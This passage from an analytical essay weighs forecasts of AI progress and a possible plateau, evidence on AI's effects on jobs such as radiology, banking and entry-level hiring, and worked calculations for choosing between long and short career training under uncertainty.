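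Forecasters with a stake in AI can still be right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Researchers used AI to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. However, 18 months of fast progress is a short test, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output.

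### Slowdowns that are not technical

Many of the earliest forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. A planner has to lower the probabilities in such forecasts to allow for politics and accidents. If there is a 20% chance that outside events will delay transformative AI beyond 2033, Todd's implied 62% falls to about 50%.

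Todd thinks regulation is one of the biggest reasons progress might be slower. He doubts it would stop AI forever, because the military and economic advantages are so large, but he thinks it could cause a long delay.

An agreed pause has some prominent supporters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. He gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. If developers kept buying chips during a pause, AI could improve very quickly afterwards.

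A war over Taiwan could stop the supply of AI chips. In February 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%, although that figure is now old. 80,000 Hours expects an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories. Existing chips elsewhere would keep running, and new American factories might restore some supply within a couple of years. War could also lead governments to spend far more on AI.

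A financial crash could delay larger training runs by several years. In a June 2025 newsletter, 80,000 Hours (2025) also listed a pandemic among the events that could make AI reach its limits sooner. But after a crash, developers would still have the chips they had already bought, so progress would probably slow before it plateaued.

Developers can also hold models back. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A gap between public releases can therefore hide continued progress, and the developer may still use the withheld model internally.

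### A starting estimate

No single limit on chips, money, power or data seems likely to cause a plateau before the end of 2033, but a failure of training methods, a long war or a strict, lasting pause could. This supports roughly the following estimate for 2027 to 2033.

| Outcome | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| Progress about as fast as before, or faster | 45% |
| A clear slowdown | 40% |
| A plateau of at least three years | 15% |

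The slowdown's probability is high because compute growth will probably fall around the end of the decade, but it is no higher because AI already seems to speed up AI research. These numbers are judgements, and a careful person could defend anything from 5% to 30% for the plateau. The stagnation assumption is less likely than a plateau because it holds only if a plateau starts soon and lasts nearly all of the seven years.

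### Revising the estimate

How much new evidence should change these numbers depends on how much more likely that evidence is if a plateau is coming than if it isn't. For example, a sceptic might start with a 30% chance of a plateau and watch for a year in which no AI model clearly beats the best previous score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose such a year has a 60% chance of happening if a plateau is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't, because developers sometimes delay or withhold their best models.

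Out of 100 possible futures, 30 contain a plateau, and the sign appears in 18 of them (60%). It also appears in 14 of the other 70 (20%). So if the sign appears,

chance of a plateau = 18 ÷ (18 + 14) ≈ 56%

If the sign does not appear, the chance falls from 30% to about 18%. Someone who starts at 15% would go up to about 35% after seeing the sign.

A second sign of a plateau raises the estimate as much as the first only if the two are independent. Withholding one model might cause a year without a record score or longer task times, so counting both signs in full would exaggerate the evidence.

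The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder, meaning AI that an AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that AI could replace all human AI researchers before 2029. After METR's assessment in November, he and his colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%.

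Such a surprise is a good reason to revise, but it can also mean the measurement is wrong. METR's lowest estimate is only a 1.1-fold speed-up, and it comes from one company and mostly from tasks with clear answers. A planner could reasonably revise in the same direction but by a smaller amount.

Forecasters should also look at the direction of their past revisions, because if they can predict the direction of the next one, their current forecast is already wrong. On an Epoch AI podcast in spring 2025, Matthew Barnett asked Erdil why he kept moving his forecasts earlier instead of adopting a much earlier date at once. Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to conclude that he was biased. In 2023, he expected AI to be able to do any remote job in about 40 years, and in 2025 he expected it in about 30. In 2026, his median forecast for full automation was 14 years away.

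### Signs to check each year

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) suggests signs that the public can follow. Newman considered AI's effect on AI research the most important sign but expected outsiders to have trouble seeing it, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment have since confirmed this. The table combines some of his signs with the measures covered so far, using rough thresholds.

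| Sign | Suggests a plateau or slowdown | Suggests continued progress |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | No clear record for a year | A rise of 14 points or more |
| Pace of research at the developers | Back to its earlier level | Still twice as fast, or faster |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue | Grows less than 1.5-fold | More than doubles |
| AI computing power sold | Growth well below 2.5-fold | Growth at 2.5-fold or more |
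| Long, messy office projects | New models no better for two years | Agents learn a job over months |
| New training methods | Nothing as important as reasoning models for several years | One every year or two |

The AI Futures Project's model makes one of these signs easier to test. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at the leading developers twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. On that trend, coding would reach about ten times normal speed by the end of 2027. Around May 2028 it would reach 20 times normal speed, which he associates with an automated coder. If coding is only three or four times normal speed at the end of 2027, progress will have fallen well behind this forecast.

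It helps to write down expectations and check them later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later data raised this estimate to about 75%. A planner can do the same on a smaller scale by listing, each December, a few tasks in the planned profession that AI cannot yet do, and testing AI on them again a year later.

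Some apparent signs of a plateau are easy to misread. One disappointing model, such as Meta's Llama 4, is weak evidence about the whole field. Slow adoption may result from regulation or habit, although Newman notes that it could also mean AI is still too inflexible to fit into real jobs. Todd underestimated small gains on hard tests in his own forecasts, and later realised that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

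A missed date is also weak evidence of a plateau. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as an illustration of one possible future, and Ord's forecast gave about a 90% chance that transformative AI would take more than three years. Even so, if 2027 ends without superintelligence, many people will probably declare *AI 2027* wrong and conclude that AI has stalled.

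## What AI does to jobs if its abilities stop improving

If AI stopped improving tomorrow, jobs would keep changing for years, because employers have only begun to use its current abilities. Even if AI plateaued from 2027 on, someone who finished training at the end of 2033 would enter a profession that had already had seven years to adapt to the AI of 2026.

### Why use lags behind ability

Suppose an AI system can draft the letter that goes to a patient's family doctor after a hospital stay. Using it to save money takes several steps, none of which requires a better model. The hospital has to connect it to the patient records, test it on its own cases and settle who pays if a wrong dose in a letter harms someone. A regulator may have to approve it. Doctors have to learn which mistakes it makes, because the system saves little time if they check every line against the notes. The hospital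 saves money only when it reorganises the work, for example by giving each doctor more patients.

Falling prices also lead employers to use AI for more of the tasks it can already do. If a task costs $50 with AI and $20 with a person, employers will keep paying the person. Epoch AI found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same task would cost less than $4 with AI a year later.

Many employers have started using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but often only outside their core work. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and turning it into lasting improvements was harder than adopting it. Use also varies by industry. Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* reports that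 65.6% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services use it, but only 16.3% in accommodation and food services.

Earlier technologies took decades to spread. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, and took about two more decades to reach half. Factories had been laid out around one steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with a big motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

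Even a single company can take decades to automate a job after the technology exists. Inventors had developed automatic telephone switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s and took about six decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024) that the operators' work was connected to nearly every other part of the company, so AT&T had to change those parts too.

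AI should spread faster than either, since most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs. A plateau might speed up adoption, because some firms now hold back for fear that next year's model will make anything they build with this year's obsolete. But if a financial crash caused the plateau, firms would have less money to spend on reorganising.

### When automating part of a job creates more of it

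The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes two opposing effects. AI can replace people at some tasks, but it also raises productivity, which can increase demand for labour. Which effect is larger in an occupation depends largely on how many of its tasks AI takes over and how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

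Take two occupations with 1,000 workers each, and let AI do a third of the tasks in both at almost no cost. Each unit of output then needs two-thirds as much labour. If wages are the only cost and employers pass on the whole saving, the price also falls by a third, and

employment after ÷ employment before = ⅔ × 1.5ᵉ

where e is the elasticity. Suppose the first occupation is tax preparers, with an elasticity of 0.3, because households need one tax return a year however cheap it is. Sales rise by only 13%, and employment falls to about 750. Suppose the second is software developers, with an elasticity of 1.5, because many businesses would like programs they can't afford today. Sales rise by 84%, and employment grows to about 1,220. The elasticities are invented, but the same technology has opposite effects in the two jobs.

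The happier result depends on how much of the cost of software is wages and on whether employers pass the saving on to customers. If wages are only half the cost, the price falls by a sixth instead of a third, and the number of developers drops to about 880. Demand would need an elasticity above 2.2 to prevent any job loss. If employers keep the whole saving as profit, sales don't rise and employment falls to 667. The firms in Genre and Parpais's survey expect no significant fall in their selling prices over the next three years, and they expect AI to reduce employment moderately.

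In *How different uses of AI shape labor demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) studied French firms between 2017 and 2020 and found that employment and sales rose after firms adopted AI. Employment grew with uses such as computer security and fell with uses such as administrative processes. These data predate ChatGPT. Also, if a firm that adopts AI grows by taking customers from its rivals, the occupation as a whole gains fewer jobs than the firm does.

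### Radiologists and bank tellers

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Ten years later, in the interview with Qureshi, Todd said their employment had gone up and they earned around $500,000 a year in the United States. He explained that they spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI halved that time, a radiologist could handle about 20% more patients, and hospitals might well want more radiologists who were that productive.

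Other data largely support this account. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) cites a study at three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images, and reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Pay figures depend on who is counted. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the average wage at about $354,000 in 2023, but this excludes self-employed doctors, including many practice owners. Someone who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have missed a well-paid career. But the other two-thirds of the job is what protects radiologists, and it will do so only while AI is bad at those tasks.

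Todd's other example is the bank teller. He says cash machines halved the staff each branch needed, which made branches cheaper. Banks therefore opened more of them, and teller employment rose for 20 years. It fell only when smartphones let customers bank online.

According to James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), the average urban bank branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, a drop of 35%, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes imply about 7% fewer tellers in urban areas (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Nationally, the number of tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, according to David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), which was slower growth than in the workforce as a whole. Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper and partly because lawmakers had relaxed the limits on where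 banks could open them.

By 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only about 364,000 tellers. Cash machines had hardly changed, and tellers had kept their jobs alongside them. Many then lost those jobs because online banking removed much of the need for branches.

### What the 2026 studies can attribute to AI

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew 10% in the other three. Their employment in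 the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, so the 19% figure is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer widens the gap, because nursing gains a worker and programming has one fewer. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

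Several details suggest that AI is contributing to the gap. It grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. It is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and doesn't appear in the same way where they mostly use it as an aid. But when the researchers account for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 and is barely distinguishable from chance. Weak demand for graduates could be a separate cause, or it could itself be a result of AI. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present the 19% as a description of the gap, not an estimate of AI's effect.

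*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found a similar pattern in hiring. It combined administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that permanent hires fell 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. That came to about 75,000 fewer hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

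Permanent contracts also ended less often, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Employers have fewer posts to fill when fewer people leave, which may explain some of the drop in hiring. Firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. The French evidence therefore supports a change in who gets hired more than an overall loss of jobs, and comparing occupations cannot prove that AI caused the change.

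In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, by contrast, Statistics Canada's Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found no statistically significant difference in employment growth between jobs that AI might replace, such as accountant and data entry clerk, jobs it would more likely assist, such as doctor and teacher, and jobs it barely touches. This held both for 15- to 29-year-olds, whose employment rose about 5% from November 2022 to December 2025, and for people aged 30 to 49, whose employment rose about 10%. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), a newer Statistics Canada study also suggests that AI is not necessarily to blame for young people's trouble finding work. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' report on the newer study.

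The weak job market for young Canadians has other possible causes, including fast population growth and the trade dispute with the United States. Royer and Tapp (2026) find in *The Weakest Link* that the weakness is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers often work in restaurants and shops, and restaurants are in the sector where Canadians use generative AI least. But an effect limited to new graduates in a few occupations could easily go unnoticed in survey data that groups everyone aged 15 to 29 together. The number of programmers and other coding professionals under 30 did stagnate while the number aged 30 to 49 grew, which fits the American pattern.

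Norway is a useful test because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that a study using three methods found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people in Sweden are finding it harder to get jobs in fields that AI affects, but links the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some exposed jobs, but nobody has shown by how much.

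Career plans can also change before hiring does. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October. Unlike payroll data, the survey links the change directly to AI, but it measures expectations rather than lost posts. People with strong feelings about AI may also have been more likely to reply. If many early-career researchers do leave, those who stay will face less competition for the remaining posts.

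### How jobs change under a plateau and under continued progress

If AI's abilities plateau, the tasks it can do stay about the same while more employers use it. Workers can see which parts of their job are at risk and have years to shift towards the other parts. New entrants may have a harder time. Suppose AI reduces the number of people an occupation needs by a quarter over ten years, and 5% of its workers retire or leave each year. Employment has to shrink by 2.8% a year, which employers can achieve without dismissals by hiring 57% fewer people than they would need to replace everyone who leaves. A trainee who graduated in the middle of those ten years would face a poor job market, even though the profession still looked stable to the people working in it.

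If AI keeps improving, the same reduction may come faster. If it took three years, employment would fall by about 9% a year, and employers would have to dismiss people even if they stopped hiring. The tasks left to people would also keep changing. A radiologist who responded to better image analysis by spending more time coordinating with colleagues might find a few years later that AI could do much of that too. Todd expects many jobs to have a period of rising productivity and pay, then decline as automation approaches 100%.

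What happens to wages near the end of that process depends heavily on whether any tasks remain. In a simple model, every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and people can move freely to whichever tasks machines can't do. Set the original wage at 1 and let machines do a share a of the tasks at a tenth of the old labour cost. If competition passes all the savings on to workers,

wage = (1 − 0.1 × a) ÷ (1 − a)

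| Share of tasks automated | Average wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| One-third | 1.45 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 90 times |
| 100% | 0.1 times |

Wages rise sharply as human work becomes the only scarce input, then collapse when machines can do the last task, because nobody will pay a person more than the machine costs. The formula doesn't apply to the last row, where the wage equals the cost of the machine. Todd describes an Epoch AI model in which wages follow a similar but gentler path. They rise tenfold even after AI can do everything, and crash years later when the economy has fully put it to use. If people always keep 1% of the tasks, wages could keep rising indefinitely.

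The simple model is too optimistic about wages during the transition. It assumes that with 99% of tasks automated, each worker produces 100 times as much as before, which would take an enormous number of machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages can fall well before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than the economy can build the capital that makes the remaining workers productive. Even if average pay rose, pay could fall for people who can't do the remaining work. If the last 1% of tasks were surgery and court judgments, for example, most people could not switch to them within a few years.

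## Deciding between a long training and a short one

A long training pays off financially only if the extra pay it brings lasts long enough to cover the cost. AI could end that extra pay at any time, even before graduation, so the decision depends on how likely this is in each year (the hazard rate). It may happen before or after AGI arrives. A law that only licensed people may do the work could protect the extra pay for years after AGI. Partial automation could end it long before AGI in a job where lower prices attract few new customers.

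### What a training is worth at different hazard rates

Suppose a six-year training costs $40,000 a year in fees and lost wages. It then adds $50,000 a year to the person's pay for 30 years, compared with the job they would otherwise have had. Money that arrives later is worth less, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. A discount rate of 3% a year allows for this. With continuous discounting,

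cost = 40,000 × (1 − e⁻⁶ʳ) ÷ r ≈ $220,000

where r is the discount rate, 0.03, and e is about 2.718.

If the hazard rate h is constant, the extra pay has a chance of e⁻ʰᵗ of still existing after t years. The hazard rate therefore shrinks future pay in the same way as the discount rate does, and the two simply add up. With k = r + h,

benefit = 50,000 × (e⁻⁶ᵏ − e⁻³⁶ᵏ) ÷ k

| Hazard rate per year | Benefit | Gain or loss after the cost |
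|---|---|---|
| 0% | $826,000 | +$606,000 |
| 5% | $352,000 | +$132,000 |
| 8.2% | $220,000 | 0 |
| 10% | $173,000 | −$47,000 |

The top row is the stagnation assumption. The training breaks even at a hazard rate of about 8.2% a year. At that rate, the extra pay has an even chance of disappearing within about 8.5 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.082), which is only two and a half years after graduation. The training can still be worth its cost because the extra pay also has a 19% chance of lasting 20 years or more.

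### Averaging over scenarios

Nobody knows the hazard rate. Suppose a person thinks 25%, 8% and 1% a year are equally likely. The table compares the six-year training with a two-year course at each rate. The course also costs $40,000 a year, but it raises pay by only $20,000 a year until the same retirement date.

| Case | Six-year training | Two-year course |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate of 25% | −$186,000 | −$37,000 |
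| Hazard rate of 8% | +$7,000 | +$65,000 |
| Hazard rate of 1% | +$467,000 | +$265,000 |
| Average of the three results | +$96,000 | +$98,000 |
| Result at the average hazard rate, 11.3% | −$74,000 | +$26,000 |

The last two rows lead to opposite decisions about the long training. Averaging the three forecasts first gives a hazard rate of 11.3%, and at that rate the long training isn't worth taking. But if we work out the result under each forecast and then average the results, the long training gains $96,000. The second method is correct because the person will live through one of the three cases, not their average. About 73% of the long training's expected benefit comes from the slowest case.

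The economist Martin Weitzman found the same effect in interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He considered projects such as limiting climate change, which pay off over centuries, when nobody can predict interest rates that far ahead. He showed that planners should average the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today in each scenario) rather than the rates themselves. Scenarios with high rates add almost nothing to that average for the distant future, so the lowest rate determines what the distant future is worth today.

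A career is much shorter than a climate project, but the effect is still large. With a constant hazard rate of 11.3% a year, the extra pay would have a 10% chance of lasting 20 years, but the average chance across the three scenarios is 34%. If the extra pay still exists at graduation, that is evidence against the fastest scenario, and the average hazard rate drops from 11.3% to 6.4%. If it still exists after 20 years, the rate is down to 2.5%.

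The long training gains money on average, but it has only a 44% chance of repaying its cost, because the extra pay has to last until 11.7 years after the training starts. The two-year course has a 58% chance, because the extra pay has to last only until 6.4 years after the course starts. It also risks at most $78,000, compared with $220,000 for the long training. So although the average gains are almost equal, the short course suits someone who would have to borrow the money, and the long one suits someone who can afford to lose it.

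If we assume that transformative AI removes all of the extra pay as soon as it arrives, we can replace the three invented hazard rates with forecasts by Benjamin Todd and Toby Ord. Under Ord's forecast, the six-year training gains roughly $180,000. Under Todd's, it about breaks even, provided the hazard rate drops to 2% a year after 2035. Two people who disagree strongly about AI could therefore both reasonably start the training, but the one who accepts Todd's forecast would have little margin for error.

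### How much the assumptions matter

The break-even hazard rate moves a lot when the costs or the pay change.

| Change to the six-year example | Break-even hazard rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| The training takes seven years | 6.6% |
| The discount rate is 5% | 6.6% |
| The extra pay starts five years after graduation | 5.1% |
| The extra pay is $30,000 a year | 4.7% |
| The training costs $20,000 a year | 13.7% |

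The row on delayed pay describes many real degrees. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Value to a Degree* quotes the economist David Deming, who concludes that college is worthwhile but that a 17-year-old has to wait until 35 or later for the reward. That wait matters little if the job market is stable, but with a substantial hazard rate it removes much of the value. The last row is closer to a funded doctorate, where the university pays the student a modest salary.

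These figures all assume that AI removes all the extra pay. If it could remove only half, the remaining half would be worth $413,000, and the six-year training would be worthwhile at any hazard rate. The most important question for a doctor or lawyer may therefore be how much of the extra pay would survive, rather than when AI will match them at the main task.

The extra pay from a qualification also depends on what the person would have earned in another job. If AI lowers pay in that other job, the qualification may keep its advantage or even become more valuable. Someone who turns down medicine because of AI and becomes a junior programmer may have chosen a job with a higher hazard rate.

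### Leaving early and training in stages

The calculation so far assumes that the trainee pays for all six years whatever happens, but real students can leave. Suppose that after two years it becomes clear which of the three scenarios is true, and that the trainee leaves if it is the fastest one. In that scenario, leaving saves $142,000 in costs and gives up $33,000 in expected benefit. The plan's average value across all three scenarios rises from $96,000 to $132,000.

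A qualification after two years would help more. If the two-year course counted fully towards the six-year training, the trainee could stop with the smaller qualification or go on. The trainee would stop in the fast and medium scenarios and continue in the slow one, which makes the plan worth $165,000, about $67,000 more than committing to either course at the start. The figure is an upper limit, because after two years the trainee would know only partly which scenario was happening. A person who starts in January 2027 would review the choice at the end of 2028. By then a fall to half the recent pace should be visible in Epoch AI's capability index, but a slowdown that began in 2029 would not be.

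Research on ordinary college students suggests that such flexibility is valuable. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, Stange used the records of American men to model students who learn from their grades whether college suits them and who must enroll to discover what jobs it could lead to. He compared letting students decide each year whether to continue with making them commit in advance. The freedom to decide each year was worth $14,900 on average in 1992 dollars, or 14% of the value of being able to attend college. For people who were close to undecided about enrolling, it was 32% of that value. About 60% of the benefit of deciding each year came from what students learned in the first year, which is a good reason to set the first review early.

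A trainee in 2027 faces the same uncertainty about ability and jobs, and also doesn't know whether AI will remove the extra pay from training. If anything, that should make the option to leave more valuable. *University Dropout Problems and Solutions* (Bertola, 2022) shows that greater uncertainty raises both the number of dropouts and the value of enrolling with the option to drop out. So a student who leaves after bad news about AI was not necessarily wrong to start.

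Leaving early has a drawback, because an unfinished degree adds little to earnings. Stange finds that lifetime earnings hardly rise with extra years of college until the fourth year, when they jump. A trainee can reduce this problem by choosing a route with useful qualifications along the way, such as a master's degree during a doctorate or a nursing qualification before medicine. *Option Value and Transitions in a Model of Postsecondary Education* treats American two-year colleges as a cheaper stepping stone of this kind, from which students can carry part of what they have learned to a harder institution.

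*The Option Value of Human Capital* points out that graduates can also take jobs that don't require a degree, so their worst outcomes are less bad than the spread of graduate wages suggests. This protects them less if AI has also reduced pay in those jobs, or if they have large debts.

People can also start training later or come back to it. In the American survey data that Yang (2025) examined in *Better late than never*, 16% of people with a bachelor's degree had finished it after age 30. In Yang's model of working lives, the freedom to start, interrupt and resume college accounts for a quarter of college's total value. People who began adult life with the least wealth valued that freedom twice as much as those with the most. However, access to college was worth much more before age 29 than after it, so people who wait for the forecast to become clear can lose some of that value.

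For each review date, a trainee can write down the money and years still needed, the qualification they would leave with, and the evidence that would make them leave. Money and years already spent don't belong on the list, because leaving doesn't bring them back. The signs of a plateau or slowdown listed earlier can be part of the evidence, but hiring and pay among recent graduates in the same field are more direct.

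### Choosing work for its effect on the world

Some people choose a career mainly for the good it does, and many of them want to influence how AI develops. For them, lost income matters less than arriving too late to help. How much they can achieve also depends on how many others already work on the problem.

In the 80,000 Hours interview from May 2026, Todd sets out the usual argument for acting as if time is short. If AGI arrives within a few years, the world will be poorly prepared and few people will be working on the dangers, so each of them will matter more. If it comes later, they can still change their plans. A reader who replied to Ord's Forethought essay added that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes soon.

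Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, credits the note to Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. The note separates how likely each arrival date is from how much good a person could do if it were true, which it calls leverage. An early arrival may give each person more leverage because fewer people are working on the problem, but it also leaves them less time to become good at the work.

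In the Forethought essay, Ord bases his case for long investments on that lost time. A new research field, an organisation or a doctorate may achieve little in three years but a great deal in fifteen. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now meets many people working on those threats who say the book inspired them.

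Ord uses another book to show how little value a long project can lose because of AI. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI.

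The 80% depends on Ord's own forecast. On Todd's figures, a five-year project that starts at the end of 2026 has only about a 50% chance of finishing in time, so it would have to do twice as much good as a quick alternative to be equally worthwhile. Many long projects could do that, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next. Ord accepts that long projects have another disadvantage, because work on AI safety may do more good now, while few people do it, than later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

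A small example shows what the disagreement depends on. A student can either sprint, learning the basics of AI safety research and starting work at once, or study for several years first. The numbers in the example are units of good done.

| Choice | If AGI comes soon | If AGI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Study | 0 | 50 |

If both cases are equally likely, sprinting is worth 3.5 and studying 25. Let p be the probability that AGI comes soon. The two choices are equal when

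5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p)

which gives p = 48 ÷ 53, or about 91%. The student should study unless they are more than 91% sure that AGI will come soon.

This result depends almost entirely on the figure of 50, which makes the trained student 25 times as effective as the sprinter in the later case. If study brought the figure to only 10, the threshold would drop to 62%. At 4, the threshold would be 29%, so a student who thought both cases equally likely should sprint. How much the training will add therefore deserves at least as much attention as the date of AGI.

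Todd thinks the increase can be very large for people at the start of their careers. Someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 to 100 times as much as a new graduate. But leverage falls as more people join the field. Weighing both, Todd advises most people to plan for an arrival somewhat later than the shortest forecasts. Students can plan for an even later one, while established people, who have less career capital left to gain, can focus on the next few years.

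A simple rule captures this advice. Another year of preparation is worthwhile as long as

growth in ability > hazard rate + yearly fall in leverage

If a student's ability to help grows tenfold over ten years, its continuous growth rate is 23% a year (ln 10 ÷ 10). A hazard rate of 11% and a guessed 10% annual fall in leverage add up to 21%. Because 23% is slightly higher, the student should keep preparing. A senior official whose ability to help grows by 5% a year should act now. The rule treats a person's contribution as if it all came at one moment, so it exaggerates the contrast between preparing and working.

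Many kinds of training include useful work. A doctoral student may publish research on AI safety in the second year, and some research jobs rarely go to people without a doctorate. Other paths need much less training. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* suggests an entry-level job or fellowship where possible, and otherwise one to three years of building a relevant skill. Anyone considering a doctorate to qualify for such work can apply for jobs first to find out whether employers require one. The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* reports that Todd encourages people to ask when their impact will peak, and that he thinks there is time for some preparation under all but the most extreme forecasts.

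There is also an argument for leaning a little towards preparing for an early arrival. Someone who does so can change course if AGI turns out to be further away, but someone who prepared for a late arrival may be unable to change course once AGI is here. Ord agrees that the world should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that people working on AI safety may have gone from insuring against it to betting on it. They don't all need to make the same choice, since some can work urgently now while others study.

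### Decisions that rest on one forecast

Treating a plateau as certain makes long training look more worthwhile than it is. At a zero hazard rate, the six-year training is worthwhile if it adds more than about $13,000 a year to pay. Averaged over the three scenarios, it has to add almost $35,000 a year. A person who assumes a plateau would accept six-year training that adds an amount between these two figures, and would lose money on average.

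Treating a plateau as impossible leads to the opposite mistake. Without the slowest scenario, and with equal weight on the other two, the $50,000 of extra pay no longer covers the cost, and the training loses $90,000 on average. It breaks even if the slowest scenario has a probability of about 16%, which is close to the 15% estimated earlier for a plateau of at least three years. But the slowest scenario could be more likely than a plateau, because it also includes cases where AI keeps improving but the law, or patients who want a human doctor, protect the extra pay.

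Fore (2025), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, reports advice of this second kind. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team, argues that these degrees take so long that AI will catch up before students graduate, and warns that doctoral students may be "throwing away" years of their lives. If AI were certain to remove the extra pay by then, he would be right that the degrees are a poor financial choice, but in the three-scenario example the extra pay has a 59% chance of lasting until graduation. Tarifi also assumes that doctors will lose their pay advantage once AI matches their knowledge, and the history of radiology gives reason to doubt this.

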